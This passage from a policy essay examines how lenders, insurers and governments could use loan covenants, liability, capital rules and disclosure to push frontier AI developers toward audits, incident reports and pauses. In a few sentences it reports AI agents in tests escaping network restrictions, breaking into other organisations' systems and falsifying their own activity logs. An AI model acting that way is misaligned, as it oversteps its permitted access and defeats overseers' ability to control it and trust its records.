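Supporters can also say that they don't need to stop AI, because a delay would give researchers more time to make it safe. The length of the delay depends on how fast computing power is growing. If a developer's computing power doubles every year and its budget is fixed, an AI campus that costs 4.9 per cent more sets it back by about 25 days. If hyperscalers instead lost all their bond funding, nobody replaced it, and their spending fell by 37 per cent, the delay would be about eight months.

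Twenty-five days is not long enough to understand even one serious incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Eight months would leave time for several such audits, if developers used the time that way.

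A delay also postpones AI's benefits. Suppose advanced AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 80,000. That is a tiny reduction to anyone who puts the chance at several per cent, but the delay has to make AI safer. If it only let less careful developers catch up, those 100,000 people would die and the danger might increase as well.

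### The 2024 ratings, reconsidered

Kemp and colleagues rated how well investor campaigns would suit various global risks, using their four conditions for success. After two years of growth and borrowing, some of their answers for AI would now be different.

| Condition | Rating in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable villain | Mixed | High for "Big Tech", still mixed for catastrophic risk |
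| A better alternative to fund | Mixed | Mixed |
| A campaign | None | Yes, but new and divided over its aims |
| Investor leverage | Medium | High over companies that need new money, low over the richest |

They called AI companies a mixed villain because the companies developing dangerous AI also did some of the leading safety research. That is still true, but campaigners now attack them for other reasons. Action Network's *Unplug AI Week of Action* advertised a series of protests in September 2026 with the stated goal of showing that "Big Tech is a climate villain". The protests concerned electricity bills, water, pollution and jobs. A company could meet most of these complaints by paying for clean power and still train the same model.

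The lack of a safe alternative has changed least. An investor who leaves coal can fund wind farms that produce the same electricity, but nobody sells a safe substitute for a frontier model. Investors can fund safety research, testing firms and security. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites a forecast that the market for reducing AI's risks will reach $276 billion by 2030. Much of that business makes AI easier to sell, so it helps frontier developers more than it competes with them.

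A campaign against frontier AI now exists. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Hendrix saw "Freeze AI" signs outside the Nasdaq, and police arrested at least four protesters who tried to block the door. But Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'* (2026) quotes a demand for leaders who will rein in the companies, give workers bargaining power over AI and share the wealth it creates. Governments would have to meet most of those demands, so the protests are closer to the stigma strategy than to an attempt to cut off the companies' money.

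Investors' leverage has risen the most. Kemp and colleagues think investors have the greatest influence when a company is raising money, and AI companies have just raised record sums. A new offering or a large refinancing gives financiers another opportunity. They have much less leverage over a profitable company whose founders control the votes, though Kemp and colleagues note that such founders respond to staff. Google chose not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone images, after its employees objected.

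### Attaching conditions to the money

Financiers could also keep funding AI companies but attach conditions. Kemp and colleagues suggest this for technologies with both good and harmful uses. Under their proposal, investors would draw up watchlists of risky companies and agree guidelines with them, such as disclosing all contracts in areas of concern and holding special board sessions on misuse. Investors would treat companies that followed the guidelines as safe investments and put increasing pressure on the rest.

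A lender can write such a demand into a covenant, a promise in a loan agreement that lets the lender charge more, withhold money or demand repayment if the borrower breaks it. The covenant's effect depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion and must pay an extra quarter of a percentage point, or $25 million a year, if it releases a model without an outside audit. If the audit would delay sales worth $2 billion, the developer will skip it and pay the penalty. A developer that needs the money to keep building will take the audit more seriously if the lender provides the loan in four instalments and withholds the next $2.5 billion until an auditor signs off.

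Conditions can also backfire. If reporting an incident allowed lenders to demand their money back, the developer would have a strong reason not to report it. A sensible covenant would include a penalty for hiding an incident but not for reporting one honestly. The covenant could also make a pause affordable. The developer in the earlier example would be $1 billion short of its rent and interest if it spent six months fixing a dangerous model. A clause letting it postpone $1 billion of payments for a year, at 8 per cent interest, would cost it $80 million.

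This fits Berk and van Binsbergen's advice to investors who want to change what companies do. They argue that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little because others will fund it, but funding a worthwhile project that would otherwise lose money can have a real effect. Pausing for safety loses money, so developers are unlikely to do it enough unless someone helps pay for it.

Most lenders would still have little financial reason to ask. Tomei and colleagues describe how an investor values an uncertain project with a simple formula:

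risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much the return might vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a project has an expected return of $300 million and a σ of $500 million. To an investor with a λ of 0.2, it is worth $300 million − 0.2 × $500 million = $200 million. If an audit halved the uncertainty, the project would be worth $250 million, so the investor should want the audit if it costs less than $50 million. But Tomei and colleagues point out that E(X) leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. Lenders may therefore ask for audits and incident reports, which also warn them of lawsuits and lost customers, long before they ask for a pause that protects other people.

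Conditions have an advantage over refusal because developers may accept them. Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. Neither could easily object to a loan covenant that held his company to that promise. A bank also risks less by asking for this condition than by refusing to lend, because it may get the condition and keep the customer.

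### Who could check?

A bank can find out whether a coal power station has closed, but it cannot tell from outside a data centre what the chips are training. Many data-centre loans also go to the companies that own the buildings. For example, a safety condition in a loan to the owners of Meta's Hyperion campus would not bind Meta unless the lease repeated it.

| Condition | Evidence the lender needs | Who could check it | How it could fail |
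|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit before a major release | Full test results and access to the model | Independent evaluators inside the company | The company chooses or pays them |
| Incident reports | Original activity logs | An outside team that can search them | The company does not recognise the incident |
| Pause at a set danger level | Results of a test defined in advance | A supervisor the company cannot dismiss | The company avoids the test or weakens it |

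Incident reports look like the easiest condition, but a covenant would have to require regular searches for incidents as well as prompt reports, because a company can report only what it has noticed. During OpenAI's tests, the agents falsified their activity logs, so a lender that relied on those logs could have received an honest but wrong report. After OpenAI disclosed what had happened, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

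How far an audit can be trusted depends on who employs the auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues say evaluators need access, independent funding and a clear way to escalate concerns. They propose paying evaluators from a pool that all developers contribute to. Lenders could also fund such a pool. A fee of one basis point (0.01%) on the $599 billion of AI-related debt issued between January and late November 2026 would raise about $60 million a year.

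Someone must have the authority to order a pause, and evaluators don't have it under the developers' current promises. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor who could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. They would start with a contract, because a law takes longer. New York's banks set a precedent before the United States had a central bank by running a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed.

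A group of lenders with a shared supervisor and a standard covenant would work similarly. After the antitrust case against the fund managers in Texas, it would also have to convince a court that it was not a cartel.

The lenders would then have to enforce the covenant. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A lender that has already lent $10 billion would be even more reluctant to act, because demanding repayment could bankrupt the borrower and leave the loan unpaid. Withholding a future instalment would be easier.

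## Can governments make financiers carry the cost?

A lender has little reason to enforce a safety condition when the harm would fall on other people. A government can give lenders a reason, most directly by making them pay for the harm. American courts threatened to do this to banks in the early 1990s, and the results are some of the best evidence on whether pressure from lenders makes companies more careful.

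### Companies that cannot pay

In 1986 the legal scholar Steven Shavell described the "judgment-proof problem". A company that could not pay for the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Because of limited liability, even large companies have this problem if the possible harm is large enough.

Suppose a chemical plant has assets of $10 million, and a leak would do $100 million of damage. Safety equipment costing $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

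| Expected yearly loss | Without equipment | With equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $5 million | $1 million |
| The plant's owner | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| The bank, if it must pay what the owner can't | $4.5 million | $0.9 million |

The equipment prevents $4 million of expected harm but saves the owner only $400,000, so the owner won't buy it. If the law makes the bank liable for the other $90 million, a bank that can see the equipment will charge a plant that has it $3.6 million a year less. The owner will then buy it. Boyer and Laffont (1994) show in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* that full liability works this way when the bank knows everything about the company.

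A bank that can't check whether the company has installed the safety equipment will assume it hasn't, and add $4.5 million to the cost of the loan either way. If the plant earns only $3 million a year, it will close, even though with the equipment it would be worth $1 million a year more to society than it costs. Boyer and Laffont found that when banks can't observe safety measures, making them fully liable stops too many projects and still produces too little care. Making the bank pay for only part of the damage can work better. For some projects, though, the share needed to change the company's behaviour is more than any bank would accept, and the government would have to subsidise the investment too.

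Lender liability can even cause more accidents, as Pitchford (1995) showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* The bank recovers its expected losses by charging higher interest, which the company pays only if it survives, so the owner has less to lose from an accident. Suppose the equipment costs $380,000. An owner with $10 million to lose would buy it because it would reduce their expected loss by $400,000. If a liable bank charged about $900,000 more for the loan, the owner would have only $9.1 million to lose. The equipment would then save $364,000, which is less than it costs, so the owner wouldn't buy it. Pitchford (2001) accepted that this effect is weaker when the lender has more bargaining power.

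### The Superfund law

Superfund, an American law passed in 1980, makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites pay to clean them up. A party that caused a small part of the pollution may have to pay the whole bill. The law exempts a lender that holds a site only as security for a loan, as long as the lender takes no part in managing the site.

Fleet Factors lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia that went bankrupt. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found hazardous waste at the plant and sued Fleet for the cost of removing it. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that a lender could be liable if its role in a company's finances gave it the "capacity to influence" waste disposal, even if it never used that influence. *Lenders and environmental policies* (Erdevig, 1991) reports that the court expected lenders to investigate borrowers and insist on proper treatment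 of waste. Soon afterwards another appeals court held that a lender could be liable only if it had actually managed the site, so a bank's risk depended on where its borrower was.

Some lenders avoided the risk instead of investigating it. In *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability*, Healy reported a preliminary American Bankers Association survey in which 63 per cent of responding lenders had rejected loan applications for fear of liability. More than 275 lenders had abandoned property held as security rather than take possession of it. But the banks were lobbying for protection at the time, and a lender that had rejected a single application counted towards the 63 per cent.

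A survey of 1,322 small firms in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996) suggests that the damage was modest. Firms with greater environmental risks were more likely to be turned down by at least one lender. These firms were not significantly less likely to get the full amount they wanted or to finish their projects, although manufacturers were. Firms that saw liability as a barrier made more use of leasing, venture capital and credit from suppliers.

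The EPA tried to protect lenders with a rule in 1992, but an appeals court struck it down two years later. Congress then wrote the protection into law in September 1996, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Congress Provides Relief to Lenders and Fiduciaries From Environmental Cleanup Liability* (1996). Buzbee (1996) notes that the change was buried in a spending act several thousand pages long. Afterwards, a lender was liable only if it took part in running the borrower's business.

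### After Congress let the banks off

Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, used the retreat to test the theories. The 1996 law removed more liability from lenders in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where the Fleet Factors ruling applied, than from lenders elsewhere. Bellon compared industrial sites in those states with sites in the rest of the country, before and after the change.

On-site pollution rose by 13.7 per cent in the three states relative to the others, and companies were 17.5 per cent more likely to break environmental rules at least once. Output did not change. Chimney emissions, which Superfund does not cover, did not change either, so a general decline in environmental standards is an unlikely explanation. The increase was larger at heavily indebted companies and for the most toxic chemicals, where lenders had the most influence and faced the largest potential losses.

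The 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* reports that investment in pollution control fell by 14.7 per cent, and again finds only small effects on production and employment. The 2021 draft reported a 37 per cent fall in one kind of pollution control, so the exact size is uncertain. Something else that happened in those three states in 1996 may also have affected investment, although Bellon checked 12 measures of their economies and public finances and found no sign of it. Banks in other states had also been nervous, which would make the estimates too low.

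Pitchford's perverse effect evidently did not dominate. Lenders facing liability charged more and may have offered shorter loans, which would let them reconsider a borrower sooner. They seem to have made companies pollute less without reducing production, which few voluntary bank policies have achieved.

Catastrophic risk is harder to handle this way because the lender can't pay for the damage either. The company in the earlier example borrowed $10 billion to launch a product with a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. If its bank were liable and had $300 billion to lose, the bank would have to charge about $3 billion more for the loan. Shareholders would still gain more than $1 billion from the product, because the bank could pay for only 3 per cent of the damage.

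A bank would probably refuse a loan that could bankrupt it, and the company would sell bonds instead. A court would struggle to collect from the thousands of funds and insurers that hold a hyperscaler's bonds. If the law made only banks liable, AI companies would have one more reason to borrow from other lenders.

### Making banks risk their own money

Regulators can also make a loan more expensive for a bank before anything goes wrong. Banks fund most of their lending with deposits and other borrowing, but must fund part of it with shareholders' money, called capital. The basic requirement is

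capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Suppose a bank's shareholders expect 10 per cent a year and its depositors receive 4 per cent.

| Risk weight | Capital behind a $100 million loan | Yearly cost of funding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8 million | 4.48% |
| 150% | $12 million | 4.72% |
| 1,250% | $100 million | 10% |

The last row shows the "one-for-one" rule that campaigners proposed for new fossil fuel projects in the European Union. A bank would have to fund every euro it lent to such a project with a euro of capital. The table somewhat overstates the cost, because shareholders might accept a lower return from a bank with less debt, but few banks would make the loan even at the lower cost.

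Supporters said the rule would protect taxpayers from "a climate-driven financial crisis", according to Sustainable Investor's *MEPs Warned Not to Scrap One-For-One Rule*. The European Parliament's economic committee rejected it in January 2023, Energy Monitor reported. The banking law the committee was amending later set the same 1,250 per cent weight for some crypto-assets, according to a European Parliament summary. European lawmakers were therefore willing to use that weight, but not on an industry that banks already financed on a large scale.

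Milder proposals have also stalled. In November 2024 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2024), recommended that insurers hold more capital against fossil fuel investments, up to 17 percentage points more for shares and up to 40 per cent more for bonds. A bond that now requires €10 of capital would require up to €14. The European Commission's new rules for insurers, reproduced in Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/269* (2026), contain only a commitment to assess these risks and consider changes later. The rules also reduce insurers' capital requirements overall.

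European and American authorities have moved in different directions. In July 2025 the European Central Bank announced that it would lower the value it assigns to some corporate bonds that banks pledge as security for its loans, depending on the issuers' exposure to climate policy. It planned to start in the second half of 2026. In October 2025 American bank regulators withdrew their guidance on how large banks should manage climate risk.

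Capital rules are poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk because they are meant to keep banks and insurers solvent. A bank needs no extra capital to lend to a dangerous company that is sure to repay, however many people the company might harm. If supervisors raised the risk weight on data-centre loans, they would probably do so because they feared a bubble. Raising it from 100 to 150 per cent would add about 24 basis points to the cost of the loan and, on the earlier assumptions, 0.6 per cent to the yearly cost of an AI campus.

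### Disclosure and public money

Making financiers publish what they fund costs much less than making them pay for it. In 2016 France began requiring insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report their exposure to climate risk. In a 2021 study for the Banque de France, Mésonnier and Nguyen found that these investors then cut their holdings of fossil fuel companies' securities by about 40 per cent compared with French banks and with financial institutions elsewhere in the euro area. This is strong evidence for the first of the four steps, but it doesn't show that the companies had more trouble raising money.

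There is some evidence that disclosure by polluters themselves reduces emissions. Britain made listed companies publish their emissions from 2013, and Downar and colleagues estimated in 2021 that those companies then emitted about 8 per cent less than comparable ones elsewhere in Europe. Companies can compare their emissions with their rivals' every year, but it is harder to see what AI developers would compare, since there is no yearly figure for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

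Governments can also withdraw their own money. In November 2021, 34 countries and five public financial institutions promised in Glasgow to end new direct public support for most fossil fuel projects abroad by the end of 2022. By 2023 their fossil fuel financing had fallen by two-thirds, to $5.2 billion, according to *Do fossil fuel finance restrictions promote renewable energy?* (Mursalov and Kovalenko, 2026). Several countries kept approving projects through loopholes.

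Mursalov and Kovalenko go further, using data on 128 countries to claim that such restrictions raise the share of renewable energy by 11.5 to 15.3 percentage points. Their study can't support this. If Britain stops financing gas projects in Africa, Africa's energy supply should change, but the study measures energy supply in the country that imposes the restriction. Its data also end in 2021, before most of the promises took effect, and 16 of the 20 countries with restrictions adopted them that year.

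The result also depends heavily on the statistical model. Without control variables, the estimated effect on renewable energy use is roughly zero. As a check, Mursalov and Kovalenko reran their analysis of renewable electricity as if the restrictions had started three years earlier, and still found a significant increase. Countries already building wind and solar power were probably the most willing to sign. Public financing did fall, but it is still unclear how much private money replaced it and what happened to emissions.

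### American money in Chinese AI

The United States already bans some private investment in AI. Since 2 January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred Americans from putting new money into Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use. The ban also covers Chinese companies developing any system trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Investors must report deals involving some less powerful systems.

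The rule covers private share purchases, joint ventures and loans that give the lender rights like an owner's. It exempts ordinary bank loans and publicly traded shares. In December 2025 Congress wrote the controls into the annual defence act, extended them to other technologies such as hypersonic weapons, and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new rules.

The controls aim to slow a military rival. They do nothing to make AI safer, because they bar investment in any Chinese developer above the threshold, whether cautious or reckless. China has plenty of capital of its own, so the government was less concerned about the money than about what comes with it, such as management advice, contacts and prestige.

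Little is known about their effect. American investors took part in about 17 per cent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, according to a 2023 count by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but many had left before the rule began. DeepSeek, which released its widely noticed R1 model in the month the rule took effect, got its money from its founder's hedge fund. A proper test would compare Chinese start-ups that had depended on American investors with similar ones that had not, much as Green and Vallee compared coal companies with different banks.

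The controls do show that a government can write a usable definition of a dangerous AI investment. Investors can ask a developer how much computing power it used, and a false answer can have legal consequences. The same computing threshold could determine which American developers must accept outside audits before they raise money.

### Insuring against a disaster

Another proposal is to make AI developers liable for the harm they do and require them to buy insurance. The insurer would then have a financial reason to inspect them. Suppose a developer must carry $20 billion of cover, and its insurer estimates a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that would use all of it. The premium would be at least $200 million a year. Outside audits that halved that chance would be worth up to $100 million a year to the developer.

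Nuclear power is the usual model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that a 1957 American law capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it could obtain. This lets victims collect quickly but leaves any damage above the cap uncompensated. AI has the same gap, and Anthropic itself has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. For example, $20 billion would cover 0.2 per cent of a $10 trillion disaster.

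Partial cover could still help if the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents. For instance, better protection against model theft might stop a $5 billion cyberattack as well as something far worse. Partial cover would help less with a danger that isn't preceded by smaller accidents, because the insurer has no reason to look for losses beyond its limit.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed filling the gap with punitive damages. Suppose a type of failure usually does little harm, but one time in a thousand would cause a $1 trillion disaster. A court that added $1 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the developer pay for the risk it had taken while it still existed. But lawyers could argue for years over whether the probability was one in a thousand or one in a million, and the lower figure would reduce the extra damages to $1 million.

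The law has not moved far in this direction. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts could already hold a developer to reasonable practice even if the whole industry did less, as a court did in 1932 with the owner of a tugboat that lacked a working radio. Voluntary safety standards might therefore carry some legal weight, though developers would not know how much until a case reached court.

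### A prospectus for everyone else

Anthropic's prospectus contains 69,800 words on risks to its shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, suggests adding a "Public Risk Statement" on the risks its products pose to everyone else. In it, the company would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic's legal form already requires it to report periodically on how it has served people affected by its conduct, but Chakravorti argues that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

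The proposal draws on a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti built with Oxfam. Most of the examples are harms that have already happened, such as a fraud-detection system wrongly flagging people in the Netherlands or doctors losing skills because they relied on AI. A statement based on such a list would contain little information about the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. To be useful for assessing that risk, it would need to include the results of dangerous-capability tests, near misses and the conditions under which the company would stop a release.

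Investors have already bought shares after reading a warning about extinction, so a second warning would probably not change the share price. It might be more useful to regulators and courts. If a company published a promise to halt a release at a certain test result and then ignored it, an injured person's lawyer could cite the broken promise in court. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A careful company might therefore say less unless it had a legal duty to publish.

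### Regulating the lender or the developer

Governments gain most from working through lenders when there are too many companies to watch directly. Thousands of small plants and workshops handle toxic chemicals, and a bank that has taken a plant as security already has reasons to visit it. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and regulators know who they are. Loan officers know much less about testing a model than about storing solvents. Regulating developers directly would also reach those that hardly need to borrow.

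Direct regulation also changes what lenders do. A December 2025 study by Hirschbühl and colleagues, described in Oppla's *Working Paper on the climate-biodiversity-pollution nexus*, examined 832 euro-area banks and 5,000 major polluters. It found that banks adjust interest rates and loan sizes in line with EU laws on pollution and nature protection. If a regulator could shut down an AI developer for skipping safety tests, lenders would start asking about the tests to protect their own money.

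Lender liability has a clearer advantage when a developer can use a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. The developer might put its riskiest training runs into a subsidiary with borrowed chips and almost no assets, so victims who sued would recover little. Making the subsidiary's financiers liable would remove much of the reason to do this. The government could also require the subsidiary to hold enough capital of its own, which in Pitchford's model works about as well as making the lender pay part of the damage. A capital requirement would be simpler to enforce, since a regulator would only have to check one company's balance sheet.
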